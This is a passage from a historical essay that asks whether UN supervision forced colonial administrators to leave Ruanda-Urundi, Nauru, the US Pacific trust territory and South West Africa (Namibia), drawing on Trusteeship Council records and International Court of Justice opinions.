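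The UN made demands and Belgium left without a stronger power compelling it, but the UN did not force Belgium out, because Belgium no longer wanted to stay by the time the Assembly made its most important demands. The case does meet the weaker grade, since the UN obtained supervised elections and a deadline for the troops to leave. The UN failed on the matters that probably affected the inhabitants most. The kingdoms separated, and tens of thousands of Tutsi refugees remained outside Rwanda. The Assembly was right to care about who would hold power afterwards, but it had few ways to influence that once Belgium had chosen its successors.

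### Resettlement plans for Nauru

Nauru, an island of nine square miles in the central Pacific, is the best candidate for a case in which the administrator was forced to leave. Australia governed it on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. All three wanted its phosphate, which their farmers used as fertiliser. The three governments had given control of the mines to the British Phosphate Commissioners, whom they appointed. In 1964 Australia needed nearly two million tons of phosphate, and Nauru supplied about half of Australia's annual phosphate imports, according to Viviani's *Nauru* (1970).

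Phosphate mining left little but coral pinnacles on Nauru's central plateau, which made up four-fifths of the island. A UN Trusteeship Council document estimated that the phosphate would run out in about thirty years and compared the pinnacles to tombstones. By 1960 the plan was certainly to mine out the island and resettle its people, and Anghie argues in *Self-Determination and Beyond* that Australia had wanted this since 1919.

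That October the three governments offered to settle individual Nauruans in Australia, Britain or New Zealand over thirty years. The Nauruans, who numbered fewer than 2,500, replied that they wanted to remain a people. Australia then looked for an island off the Queensland coast. The Nauruans preferred Fraser Island, but a survey concluded that it could not support them. UNSW's *How the entire nation of Nauru almost moved to Queensland* (2016) reports that they thought this a convenient excuse, and that archival records show the timber industry fiercely opposed the idea.

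In 1963 Australia proposed moving the Nauruans to Curtis Island instead. The partner governments would pay about £10 million for housing and other costs. The Nauruans would own the land, become Australian citizens and run most of their own affairs, but the island would remain Australian territory. The Nauruans offered to leave defence, foreign affairs, civil aviation and quarantine to Australia if it recognised them as a sovereign state. Australia refused, and the talks collapsed in August 1964. The Nauruans decided to stay on Nauru and seek independence there.

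In the mid-1950s the Trusteeship Council had urged Australia to intensify the search for a new home for the Nauruans, and the visiting mission of 1962 thought resettlement economically unavoidable. The mission sympathised with the Nauruans' wish to stay together but did not expect them to do so on Nauru. It doubted that another island was the best choice and suggested a single Nauruan community in Australia. The Nauruans had to persuade the UN, as well as Australia, that it was reasonable for 3,000 people to want their own country.

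### How the Assembly came to name 31 January 1968

The Trusteeship Council asked Australia in 1961 to set realistic target dates for Nauru's independence, and Australia refused. The Nauruans' elected Local Government Council could still do little more than advise. It told the Trusteeship Council's 1962 mission that if Australia would not take a risk with the Nauruans, they would "look around and request another Administering Authority". The mission and the Trusteeship Council supported the Nauruans' request for a legislature, but Australia made only minor changes in 1963.

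At the failed talks of 1964, the Nauruans proposed independence in January 1967. In June 1965 they moved the date to 31 January 1968, the anniversary of the day in 1946 when the survivors of a wartime deportation came home. Japan had sent 1,200 Nauruans to Truk, an atoll in the Caroline Islands, and many had died there. Australia agreed to a legislature but thought it inappropriate to set a date for independence. It offered to discuss "further political progress" after the legislature had worked for two or three years.

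The Assembly then adopted the date the Nauruans had proposed, a day that mattered to them. According to the UN Trusteeship Council, resolutions 2111 (XX) of December 1965 and 2226 (XXI) of December 1966 recommended independence "not later than 31 January 1968". The Assembly's support made it harder for Australia to treat the date as only the Nauruans' opening position in negotiations.

Australia still tried to keep some control. In June 1967 the partner governments proposed self-government with Australia in charge of defence and foreign affairs. When the Nauruans refused, the governments suggested independence with a treaty that would give Australia the same powers. Liberia's delegate told the UN Trusteeship Council that this proposal put a condition on independence, contrary to the Charter, and that Australia should withdraw it. The head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, offered to negotiate a treaty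 of friendship, but only after independence. The governments gave way on 24 October.

A week later the governments asked for the Australian administrator to meet the whole Local Government Council and explain why the date would be difficult to keep. The Nauruan delegation called this "highly objectionable", since the governments' own delays had caused most of the difficulties. The Assembly unanimously agreed in December to end the trusteeship, according to Hansard (1968), and Nauru became independent on 31 January.

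### The Nauruans' bargaining over phosphate

The UN could demand independence, but it could help less with phosphate, which the Nauruans cared about at least as much. Members of the Trusteeship Council thought the Nauruans deserved a larger share of the proceeds but did not know how the industry's costs and prices worked. When the 1962 mission asked for the figures, Australia supplied the price of finished fertiliser in various countries, which concealed how little the Commissioners charged for the raw phosphate.

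The Nauruans did not know either, and Australia would not let them bring their own adviser. In November 1963 DeRoburt suggested raising the royalty by half. The Commissioners agreed so quickly that the Nauruans became suspicious and rejected the increase. According to Viviani, criticism in the Trusteeship Council persuaded Australia to allow them an adviser the following July. Australia vetoed their first choice, but Helen Hughes, an economist at the Australian National University, helped them compare Nauru's royalties with those elsewhere.

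By 1965 the Nauruans had hired consultants, who calculated that similar phosphate from French Polynesia sold for £6 4s a ton, while the Commissioners charged £2 10s for Nauru's. The partner governments had in effect been making the Nauruans subsidise farmers in the partner countries. The total royalty rose from 3s 8d a ton in 1964 to 17s 6d in 1965–66.

The governments then offered the Nauruans half the industry's profits. The Nauruans first proposed that the Commissioners should mine as their agents, but when the governments insisted on a veto over management, they demanded the whole industry. In the New Zealand Press Association's *Independence Terms Soon*, DeRoburt said that by May 1967 the two sides disagreed only about how soon the Nauruans would get it. The governments wanted to hand it over in five years, and the Nauruans wanted it in three. Under the agreement of June 1967, the Nauruans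 would buy the industry's assets and take full control in 1970. In return, they promised to sell the three governments two million tons a year at an initial price of $11 a ton.

Australia therefore gave up the mines before it gave up political control. It no longer needed to govern Nauru to secure phosphate, though it would have to trust an independent country to keep a contract. This arrangement, which the Nauruans had brought about themselves, made it much easier for Australia to leave.

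### Did the UN force Australia out?

Australia wanted to stay in some form, at least until 1967. The UN demanded independence by a particular day, and Australia left on that day. No stronger power threatened it. Britain and New Zealand tried to influence Australian policy, according to a summary of The Book Place's *Documents on Australian foreign policy* (2025), but they were partners in the trusteeship and did not compel Australia to act.

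The UN's effect on when Australia left is harder to judge. H. E. Maude, a former British colonial official, argued in the foreword to Viviani's book that Nauru would have won neither political nor economic control without the Trusteeship Council. He pointed to Ocean Island, 165 miles away, which had the same kind of phosphate and the same Commissioners but belonged to a British colony outside the trusteeship system. Its people, the Banabans, had once received a higher royalty than the Nauruans. By 1967 they received 70 cents a ton, while the Nauruans received $4.50. Britain took more than $3.50 a ton from Ocean Island's phosphate to pay for the rest of the colony.

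The comparison with Nauru is striking but imperfect. Most Banabans had lived since 1945 on Rabi, the Fijian island where Britain had moved them, so they were in a weaker position to demand control of their old home. They also had no leader in the position of Nauru's DeRoburt, whose people still lived beside the mines.

DeRoburt told the UN Trusteeship Council in November 1967 that its visiting missions had been "instrumental" in Nauru's progress towards independence (*Provisional Verbatim Record of the Thirteen Hundred and Twenty-Second Meeting*, 1967). He was sitting with the Australian delegation and thanked Australia in the same speech, so this may have been partly politeness. But he had attended the Council's sessions since 1962 and had used them to press his case. Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, also describes him as using the trusteeship system to push for independence.

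Australia later gave a different account when Nauru sued it at the International Court of Justice. It said that the partner governments had rethought their policy in late 1966 and early 1967. They had decided that Nauru's small size was no particular reason to deny it self-determination, and that it could become independent in 1968 if it wished, provided the governments had reasonable security of supply. This account does not mention the Assembly's deadline. But Australia was defending its conduct in court, and a government that had already accepted full independence had no obvious reason to spend the summer of 1967 asking to keep control of defence and foreign affairs.

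Nauru probably qualifies as a forced exit. The Nauruans did most to bring it about, but they relied on rights that the trusteeship gave them and on a forum where Australia had to explain every refusal. Our five conditions do not require the supervisor to have acted alone. Without the UN, Australia would very likely have offered the Nauruans local self-government in the late 1960s and kept its other powers for some years longer.

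But this is weak evidence that a supervisor can remove a determined guardian. Australia had an elected government and a free press. Once it had a contract for the phosphate, it had no strategic need for Nauru, and it expected the deposits to run out within a generation. Obeying the Assembly never required Australia to give up something it could not replace.

The UN also ended the trusteeship without settling who would repair the land. The Nauruans wanted the partner governments to pay for restoring the land they had mined before July 1967. The governments refused, and a committee of experts had judged it impracticable to replace soil across the mined areas. DeRoburt told the Council that Nauru would pursue the claim but that the dispute need not delay independence. Nauru took Australia to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two countries settled out of court.

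### The Pacific islands under the United States

The United States governed the Marshall, Caroline and Northern Mariana Islands as a strategic territory, so it answered to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The Trusteeship Council still examined reports and petitions, but the General Assembly could not set a deadline for these islands as it did for Nauru.

In 1954 the people of the Marshall Islands discovered how little this supervision could do for them. On 1 March the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was far more powerful than its designers had expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands. In April the Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the tests or, if that was impossible, to have the Americans take better precautions. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions but did not ask the United States to stop. According to the United Nations,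 the Council responded to further petitions two years later by noting in a resolution that the United States considered more tests necessary for international peace and security. The tests continued until 1958.

The United States could cite the Charter in support of this, since it listed international peace and security as the first aim of trusteeship and the wards' welfare as the second. Maude, who praised the Trusteeship Council for its work on Nauru, accused it of "pusillanimity" over American plans in the islands.

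The United States also told the Council in the 1950s that it could not estimate when the islands would be ready for self-government. Much later it negotiated a separate arrangement with each island group. The Northern Marianas became an American commonwealth. The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia became self-governing in "free association" with the United States, which kept responsibility for their defence. The Security Council ended the trusteeship for these three in December 1990.

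Palau took longer, partly because its voters had adopted a constitution in 1979 that restricted nuclear weapons, and the United States wanted its forces free to operate there. The constitution required a three-quarters majority to approve an agreement allowing this, and successive referendums fell short until voters lowered the threshold in 1992. They approved free association with the United States the next year, and Palau became independent on 1 October 1994. It would have left American administration sooner if its voters had accepted American terms earlier.

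The case fails most of the five conditions. The United States wanted to keep its military rights and did, no supervisor with authority over it demanded that it leave by a certain date, and it gave up administration on terms it had negotiated. Even the weaker grade is doubtful, because although trusteeship probably made it harder to annex the islands outright, we cannot identify a date that the UN moved earlier.

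### Supervised territories and their neighbours

If UN supervision sped up independence, trust territories should generally have become independent before similar colonies nearby. The table compares each territory with one or more neighbours that were not under trusteeship.

| Trust territory | Independence | Neighbour | Independence | Trust territory was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | December 1961 | Uganda | October 1962 | 10 months earlier |
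| Tanganyika | December 1961 | Kenya | December 1963 | 2 years earlier |
| French Togoland (Togo) | April 1960 | Dahomey (Benin) | August 1960 | 3 months earlier |
| Ruanda-Urundi (Rwanda and Burundi) | July 1962 | Belgian Congo | June 1960 | 2 years later |
| New Guinea | September 1975 | Papua | September 1975 | at the same time, as one country |
| Nauru | January 1968 | Ocean Island, as part of Kiribati | July 1979 | 11 years earlier |
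| Palau | October 1994 | Guam | still American | earlier |

Outside the Pacific, the differences are small, and one runs in the opposite direction. They are easy to explain without the UN. Kenya had a large, influential white settler population and had been through an armed revolt. Uganda had to settle the position of Buganda, a powerful kingdom within it. Tanganyika had neither problem to the same extent, and it had one dominant nationalist party. Dahomey followed Togo within months because France was leaving nearly all its West African colonies that year.

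The neighbours are also an imperfect comparison because supervision may have affected them too. Togo's supervised election may have encouraged people in Dahomey, and Tanganyika's independence may have made it harder for Britain to refuse independence to Kenya. If so, supervision also sped up independence in colonies the UN did not supervise, and the small gaps in timing understate its effect. Influence also ran the other way, since the Gold Coast, an ordinary British colony, became independent before any trust territory except the part of Togoland that joined it. From 1960 the General Assembly was calling for independence in every colony, so the neighbours were no longer free of UN pressure.

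Australia governed both New Guinea and Papua, but only New Guinea was under trusteeship. Comparing them ought to be the best test of trusteeship's effect, but Australia had merged their administrations in 1949, so they were bound to leave Australian rule together. In June 1960 a committee of the Trusteeship Council tried to agree on time limits for New Guinea and failed. When the committee's other recommendations were put to a vote, Australia's delegate was reluctant to accept even a request to increase local representation on councils "rapidly", although he did not press the objection. The exchange is in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Eleven Hundred and Twenty-Seventh Meeting* (1960).

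Australian politics seems to have had more to do with when Papua New Guinea became independent. An Australian parliamentary sub-committee, quoted in a note to *Letter Barnes to Hasluck*, recommended transferring power step by step and thought this would be easier before 1976 than afterwards. It also reported that some people in the territory feared independence, which it dismissed as a "neurosis". Gough Whitlam, who was elected prime minister in December 1972, was committed to rapid change there, according to Hunt and Henningham in *Documents on Australian Foreign Policy*. The territory became independent less than three years after his election.

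The UN had asked Australia for a timetable for New Guinea's independence, and Australia had resisted. No stronger power forced Australia to leave, and the timing of its exit followed a change of government in Canberra. UN supervision may have helped bring both Papua and New Guinea to independence sooner by keeping the question open, but we can't determine whether it did from the fact that they became independent on the same day.

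The effect of supervision would be hard to measure statistically, because there were only eleven trust territories, governed by seven states, and most became independent in a short period when the European empires were breaking up anyway. A model could estimate the average gap between trust territories and other colonies, but not easily how much of it came from supervision rather than from each guardian's policy or the strength of each nationalist movement. The widest gaps in the table involve Nauru and Palau, two very small countries where one agreement over phosphate or military bases could bring forward or delay independence by years.

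## South West Africa: the longest refusal to leave

Australia left Nauru on the day the General Assembly had named, but South Africa resisted its supervisor more openly and for longer than any other guardian. It stayed in South West Africa, now Namibia, for more than 23 years after the Assembly declared that it had no right to be there.

South West Africa never came under trusteeship, so the General Assembly tried to supervise it directly. When South Africa denied that the Assembly could do this, the Assembly turned to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague. The Court considered the territory six times between 1950 and 1971.

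### A request to annex

In January 1946 South Africa told the UN that it would find out what the inhabitants wanted and submit its decision to the Assembly "for judgment". Later that year it asked the Assembly to approve the territory's incorporation into South Africa, and reported that most of the Africans it had consulted were in favour. The Assembly refused on 14 December, partly on the ground that the African inhabitants were not yet politically advanced enough to express a considered opinion. This was an awkward argument for an organisation committed to self-determination, but the Assembly also had good reason to distrust a consultation that the guardian had run alone.

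South Africa dropped the plan. In 1947 it assured the UN that it would govern "in the spirit of the existing Mandate", and it forwarded a resolution of its parliament in favour of continued reports. Its attitude hardened after the National Party, which introduced apartheid, won the 1948 election. In July 1949 South Africa told the secretary-general that it no longer saw any "real benefit" in reporting and would stop. That year it also gave the territory's white voters seats in the South African parliament. It was increasingly treating the territory as a province, although it had not announced an annexation.

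### The opinion of 1950

In December 1949 the Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion, a statement of the law that does not bind the states concerned. It asked whether South Africa still had obligations under the mandate, whether it had to accept trusteeship, and who could change the territory's status. South Africa answered that the mandate had lapsed because the League no longer existed.

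The International Court of Justice's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) rejects this argument. The Court reasoned that a mandate was an international institution for the benefit of the inhabitants, not an ordinary contract between the League and a government, and that the League had only supervised it. It added that South Africa's authority in the territory came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, the authority had lapsed too. South Africa therefore could not keep its rights under the mandate while dropping its duties.

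Supervision was a harder problem, because nobody had expressly transferred the League's supervisory functions to the UN. South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants, such as promoting their welfare and restricting forced labour, had never depended on the League and clearly survived. But it had owed its annual reports to the League Council, which no longer existed. The Court decided by twelve votes to two that South Africa now owed reports and petitions to the UN. It reasoned that the inhabitants' rights would have little protection without a supervisor, that the Charter preserved those rights until a trusteeship agreement replaced the mandate, and that the Assembly could supervise in a similar way to the League. It also relied on promises South Africa had made in 1946 and 1947, some of them while asking for permission to annex the territory.

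South Africa did win on trusteeship. The Court held, by eight votes to six, that South Africa had no duty to place the territory under the new system, because the Charter required an agreement and neither side could impose its terms on the other. Some dissenters replied that this made the Charter's warning against delaying such agreements meaningless. But the judges agreed unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status without the UN's consent.

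The Court also held that the Assembly's supervision should not exceed the League's and should follow the League's procedure as far as possible. The Assembly set up a committee to negotiate on that basis, and the committee offered South Africa a close copy of the old system, including a new commission to do the work of the Permanent Mandates Commission. South Africa refused to accept any UN supervision, and further talks between 1952 and 1959 also failed.

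Meanwhile, the Court gave two more opinions. In 1955 it allowed the Assembly to decide questions about the territory by its usual two-thirds majority, and in 1956 it allowed an Assembly committee to hear petitioners. These opinions improved the supervision procedure, but South Africa, the guardian, would not take part in it. In July 1961, when a UN committee wanted to investigate conditions in the territory, South Africa's foreign minister, Eric Louw, threatened to detain its members and send them back, according to South African History Online's *UN committee is barred to enter SA*.

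### Ethiopia and Liberia go to court

Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa in November 1960 because a judgment in a dispute between states, unlike an advisory opinion, is binding, and the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Both had belonged to the League, and the mandate allowed any League member to take a dispute about the mandate's provisions to the international court. They complained that South Africa had failed to promote the inhabitants' welfare, had built military bases, had tried to alter the mandate without consent and had stopped reporting.

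The Court decided in 1962 that it had jurisdiction, and heard arguments and testimony for much of 1965. On 18 July 1966 it dismissed the case without ruling on any of the complaints. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie with his casting vote. A death, an illness and one judge's withdrawal had changed the balance of the bench since 1962.

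The International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966) distinguishes two kinds of provision in a mandate. Some gave other League members rights for themselves or their citizens, and a member could sue to protect those rights. Others covered the treatment of the inhabitants. The mandatory owed these duties to the League as a body, so only the League's organs could insist that it carry them out. The Court therefore held that although Ethiopia and Liberia had been entitled to bring a case, they had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the people it governed.

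The two countries had argued that individual League members must have the right to sue, because otherwise a mandatory could flout its mandate. They said the League's Council could not impose its views on a mandatory, and an advisory opinion would not be binding. The Court replied that it could not create a right just because one seemed desirable. It said that the system had worked through discussion and negotiation, and that most obligations between states had never been enforceable in court.

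This was a fairly accurate account of how the League had worked, but the inhabitants could not sue either, so no court could enforce the duties that South Africa owed them. The governments that had paid for six years of litigation were angry. AALCO, an organisation that advises Asian and African governments on law, complained that after so much effort and expense the crucial questions remained open, including whether apartheid violated the mandate.

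### The Assembly revokes the mandate

South Africa's victory in court probably hastened the loss of its mandate. Its opponents had failed to get a binding judgment, but decolonisation had given them a large majority in the UN General Assembly. On 27 October 1966, just over three months after the court ruled, the Assembly passed resolution 2145 (XXI), *Question of South West Africa* (1966). It declares that South Africa has failed to ensure the inhabitants' well-being and has "disavowed the Mandate", that the Mandate is "therefore terminated", and that the territory now comes under the UN's "direct responsibility".

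The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 114 votes to two, with South Africa and Portugal against and Britain, France and Malawi abstaining. The United States voted in favour, as did Australia, Belgium and New Zealand, which had all been mandatories. Australia still governed Nauru and New Guinea, and evidently did not see the precedent as a threat. South Africa rejected the resolution as a breach of international law.

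In May 1967 the Assembly created a council to administer the territory until independence. The council was to arrange the transfer with South Africa, then go to the territory and take over. South African History Online's *Entering Namibia without visas* (1989) describes some informal talk at the UN of making the journey, but nobody seemed serious. At the end of 1967 five Americans without South African visas tried to fly to Windhoek, the capital, in two chartered planes, but the pilots turned back after South African warnings. The newsletter *Southern Africa* reported in 1968 that a UN team had also failed to get in.

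The *Report of the United Nations Council for Namibia* (1968) shows how little the council could do from New York. It held 21 meetings in about six months. Much of its practical work concerned travel documents for Namibians abroad. These were useless unless some country agreed to let the holders return, so the council was negotiating with Tanzania and Zambia. When South Africa passed a law dividing much of the territory into ethnic "homelands", the council complained by letter to the Security Council, but the law took effect. The council expected South Africa to uproot some 59,000 Damara and 24,000 Herero people. It also demanded the release of Namibians whom South Africa had deported and convicted as terrorists, though South Africa's foreign minister had already written that their release could not "be discussed".

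Thirty-one of these prisoners appealed on the ground that South African courts had no jurisdiction over them once the Assembly had ended the mandate. The case directly tested whether the revocation had any effect in South African law, and the appeal court rejected their argument. Over the following years, according to the United Nations, the council issued a decree on the territory's natural resources and held hearings on uranium mining. Although the council had the legal title of a government, South Africa still controlled the territory.

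### The Court tells South Africa to withdraw

The Assembly had no power to remove South Africa, so it asked for help from the Security Council, which can make binding decisions. In 1969 the Council called on South Africa to leave by 4 October. South Africa ignored the deadline. In resolution 276, of 30 January 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings that implied it was legal. Six months later the Council asked the Court what legal consequences followed.

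South Africa had serious arguments against the revocation. The Covenant gave the League no express power to dismiss a mandatory, and the UN could hardly inherit a power the League had lacked. The Assembly could normally make only recommendations. It had condemned South Africa without a detailed investigation, and had arguably acted as judge in its own case. France agreed that the Assembly had exceeded its authority.

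The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) holds that a party may end an agreement the other side has seriously broken, even if the text does not say so. The Court reasoned that the guardian's consent, which van Rees of the Mandates Commission had thought essential in 1931, could not be necessary, because a wrongdoer would never give it. The Assembly had acted in its proper role as supervisor, and South Africa's refusal to report was beyond dispute. The Court also quoted Smuts's plan of 1918, under which the League could take a mandate away for "flagrant and prolonged abuse". The Court thought the same principle applied to South West Africa, although Smuts had not meant his plan for Germany's colonies.

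In a separate declaration, the Court's president, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, notes that South Africa's lawyer conceded the League could have expelled a mandatory and then revoked its mandate without its vote. The League therefore had a lawful way to dismiss a guardian, though it never used it.

South Africa also claimed a right to the territory by conquest and long occupation, and said its rule benefited the inhabitants and they wanted it. It proposed a plebiscite, supervised by itself and the Court, to let the inhabitants choose between South African and UN administration. The Court refused because it had concluded that the mandate had validly ended and that it needed no more evidence. Zafrulla Khan suggested that South Africa agree to withdraw first, after which the UN could hold a vote. That order was sounder, because under South Africa's plan people would have been voting on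 a government that controlled the police and was moving whole communities from their homes.

The Court advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa must withdraw its administration immediately and, by 11 votes to 4, that other UN members must not recognise or support South Africa's presence. They were not to make treaties with South Africa covering the territory, send consuls there, or enter into economic dealings that might entrench South African control. The Court made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, because ignoring them would hurt only the inhabitants.

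The Court acknowledged that calling a situation illegal does not end it. South Africa stayed where it was.

### Strike and war

The opinion had more effect inside the territory. Within days, the leaders of two large Lutheran churches, Leonard Auala and Paulus Gowaseb, wrote an open letter to South Africa's prime minister that condemned apartheid and called for independence. Their churches had many African members and had mostly avoided politics until then.

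In December 1971 contract workers from Ovamboland, in the north, began a strike that grew to more than 13,000 people and closed many of the mines. They objected to a labour system that sent men south on fixed contracts, forbade them to bring their families and made it a crime to leave a job. The authorities changed some of the rules, but also sent in troops and imposed emergency powers in Ovamboland. The Court's opinion helped prompt the strike by encouraging people to think South African rule might end. But the workers had ample reason to strike without it, and we can't separate the two influences precisely.

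The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), the main independence movement, had been fighting South Africa since August 1966. The war remained small until Angola, the territory's northern neighbour, became independent from Portugal in 1975. South African troops invaded Angola but failed to stop a Marxist movement, helped by Cuban soldiers, from taking power. SWAPO could then operate from bases in southern Angola.

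The war in Angola also brought in the United States. The historian Saunders, in *The United States and Namibian Independence, c. 1975-1989*, explains that Washington had little interest in the territory for its own sake. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, feared that the Soviet Union and Cuba would gain influence there as they had in Angola, and decided to work for a peaceful transfer of power to a moderate government. Saunders adds that the territory's special status in international law made it easier to press South Africa to leave than to press it over apartheid at home. The Assembly and the Court had done most to maintain that status.

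### A plan that waited ten years

In January 1976 the Security Council passed resolution 385, which called for South Africa to transfer power through an election under UN supervision. The next year five Western members of the Council (the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Canada) formed a "Contact Group" to negotiate the details. Many countries wanted mandatory sanctions against South Africa, but the five did not, partly because they traded with it. They therefore needed to show that diplomacy could achieve something.

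The UN had earlier demanded that South Africa hand over the territory at once. The Contact Group proposed that South Africa keep administering it until independence, while a large UN mission monitored the police, the troops and an election for an assembly that would write a constitution. The UN's representative had to be satisfied that the election was free and fair. The plan left out Walvis Bay, the only good port, which South Africa claimed. By the end of July 1978 both South Africa and SWAPO had accepted the plan, and the Security Council adopted it in September as resolution 435.

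South Africa then declined to carry out the UN plan for a free election. SWAPO, the likely winner, had declared "scientific socialism" its goal and got most of its weapons from communist countries. In December 1978 South Africa held its own election without the UN. SWAPO boycotted it, and parties friendly to South Africa won. The Security Council had already declared the election null and void, and no other state recognised the result as independence.

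After a conference in Geneva failed in January 1981, the General Assembly asked the Security Council for comprehensive sanctions. United Nations University's *South West Africa (Namibia) (1963–1988)* (2024) recounts that in April France, Britain and the United States vetoed four draft resolutions that would have imposed mandatory sanctions of varying scope. In September an emergency session of the Assembly voted 117 to none, with 25 abstentions, to urge sanctions anyway, but its resolution was not binding. The Security Council's only mandatory sanction on South Africa was an arms embargo imposed in 1977.

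Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, made South Africa's departure from the territory conditional on Cuba withdrawing its troops from Angola, which the UN plan had not required. Chester Crocker, who was in charge of the administration's African policy, thought this "linkage" would give South Africa a reason to agree. Sam Nujoma, SWAPO's leader, thought it proved that the Americans did not really want the territory to become independent.

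Saunders rejects the charge of bad faith, since the Americans had recognised early that SWAPO was mainly a nationalist movement and were prepared to see it win. He also thinks the talks were already deadlocked when Reagan took office. Donald McHenry, who had led the American side under President Carter, believed the talks were still making progress and a little more pressure might have succeeded. Even if Crocker was sincere, linkage gave South Africa a respectable excuse to wait, and the United States had helped to remove the threat of sanctions that might have made waiting harder.

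### Why South Africa agreed in 1988

By the second half of the 1980s, staying had become more expensive. South Africa was paying for a war in Angola and for much of the territory's government. In 1985, during a revolt in South Africa's black townships, American banks refused to renew short-term loans, and the country had to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt. The following year the United States Congress imposed trade and investment sanctions over Reagan's veto. These measures were mainly a response to apartheid inside South Africa, but they reduced the money available for holding on to South West Africa.

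The fighting in Angola also became more dangerous. In late 1987 South African forces stopped an Angolan offensive against UNITA, a rebel movement they supported, and drove the Angolan army back to the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Cuba increased its force in Angola to about 50,000. South African attacks on Angolan positions near the town failed in February and March 1988. Cuban troops meanwhile advanced through south-western Angola towards the border with South West Africa. In June Cuban aircraft bombed South African positions at the Calueque dam, just north of the border, and about a dozen South African soldiers died in the day's fighting.

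The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end costly foreign wars and improve relations with the United States. It encouraged Angola and Cuba to settle, while Crocker chaired talks between those two countries and South Africa from May to December 1988. Soviet and American officials suggested 29 September, the tenth anniversary of resolution 435, as a target date. The parties missed it but signed agreements in New York on 22 December. South Africa would begin to carry out resolution 435 on 1 April 1989, and Cuba would withdraw all its troops from Angola in stages by July 1991.

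South Africa gained a lot in return for leaving. Cuban troops would leave Angola, and the African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid, would lose its military bases there. South Africa would also keep Walvis Bay, so any new government would depend heavily on South Africa. SWAPO had accepted principles for a liberal democratic constitution in 1982, which made a SWAPO victory less alarming.

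### The dispute over Cuito Cuanavale

Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, presented Cuito Cuanavale as the defeat that forced South Africa to give up the territory. Many people in southern Africa agree. Nelson Mandela told a crowd in Cuba in 1991 that the South African army's defeat at Cuito Cuanavale had helped make his own freedom possible.

South African generals replied that they had not lost. They had committed only about 3,000 men and lost a few dozen, while Angolan losses ran into the thousands. They had already saved UNITA and, they said, had never planned to capture the town. On this account, South Africa left because the war cost too much and the talks offered the Cuban withdrawal it wanted.

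The generals are probably right that South Africa could have fought on, but this does not explain why their forces kept attacking near the town or why the attacks failed. The Cuban advance to the border may have mattered more than the siege itself. It showed that South Africa would need many more troops, and have to accept many more white casualties, to control southern Angola as before. South Africa's air force was also losing its advantage, and the UN arms embargo made modern aircraft hard to obtain.

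Even Saunders describes the fighting in different ways. In his article on American policy he calls it a "military stalemate", but in *Decolonization in Southern Africa* (2017) he writes that South Africa negotiated after "a severe set-back". Both can be true if South Africa had expected to dominate the area and found that it could not. The agreement looks more like the result of a stalemate than of a rout, because a victorious Cuba would not have needed to promise to leave. Military pressure best explains why South Africa negotiated seriously in 1988, and the Cuban withdrawal explains why it could present the result at home as a success.

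Saunders attributes the settlement to a lucky combination of the stalemate, the end of the Cold War and the effects of the township revolt. He doubts that anything short of full-scale sanctions would have made South Africa withdraw earlier, and thinks limited sanctions might have made it more stubborn. Nobody tried full-scale sanctions, so his view is hard to test. But the financial pressure of the mid-1980s suggests that South Africa was more vulnerable than Western governments had assumed when they vetoed sanctions in 1981.

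### What the UN contributed

The UN's plan nearly failed on its first day. SWAPO had not taken part in the 1988 talks, and on 1 April 1989 its fighters crossed from Angola into the territory in breach of the ceasefire. Few of the UN's soldiers had arrived, and the UN relied on the army of South Africa, the guardian it was supervising, to keep South Africa's own departure on schedule. The UN's representative, Martti Ahtisaari, allowed South African forces to leave their bases, and they killed some 300 SWAPO fighters.

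The plan survived, however. SWAPO won 41 of the assembly's 72 seats in the election that November, too few to write the constitution alone. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, and the UN's secretary-general presided at the ceremony. Because the plan already existed, the parties did not have to argue in 1988 about who would run the election and who would govern in the meantime. South Africa and SWAPO had both accepted it in 1978, so neither could easily claim that its enemies had invented it.

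The UN also kept the territory legally separate from South Africa, as the League had done. South Africa ruled it much as if it owned it, but could not get other governments to agree that it did. This made the elections South Africa held there in 1978 much less useful to it. A friendly local government might have let South Africa keep its influence while claiming to have left, but other states would not recognise independence without UN-supervised elections.

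Walvis Bay offers a rough comparison. Britain had taken the port before Germany colonised the land around it, so the port was never part of the mandate. South Africa gave up the mandated territory in 1990 but kept the port until 1994. The Security Council had supported the port's return to Namibia as early as 1978, so South Africa was under some pressure there too, and a deep-water harbour was worth more to it than most of the desert. But South Africa had a plausible legal claim to the port and was able to keep it out of the plan altogether.

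Supervision did not bring Namibia independence sooner than nearby countries gained it. Botswana had joined the UN ten days before the Assembly revoked South Africa's mandate. Angola and Mozambique became independent in 1975 and Zimbabwe in 1980, and none of these countries had been under mandate or trusteeship. Independence was harder to achieve in Namibia because its guardian, South Africa, bordered it and its white settlers had close ties to South Africa.

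### Was it a forced exit?

Namibia meets the first three of our five conditions more clearly than any other territory. South Africa wanted to stay, and had twice asked to annex the territory. The Assembly, the Security Council and the Court all told it to leave, and it eventually did.

South West Africa fails the fourth condition, which requires that the guardian left when it did because of the supervisor's action. South Africa ignored the revocation of 1966, the deadline of 1969 and the opinion of 1971, and it shelved resolution 435 for ten years after accepting the plan. Because the UN's demand hardly changed between 1978 and 1988, changes involving Cuban troops, foreign banks and Soviet policy explain the timing much better.

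Decades of UN rulings may have shortened South Africa's stay. They plausibly isolated the country, encouraged resistance in the territory and supported the arms embargo, so that the war and the debt crisis hurt more than they otherwise would have. But apartheid would have brought South Africa embargoes, isolation and a financial crisis even if it had never held a mandate, and we cannot identify a year in the 1990s or later when it would have left without the UN's action.

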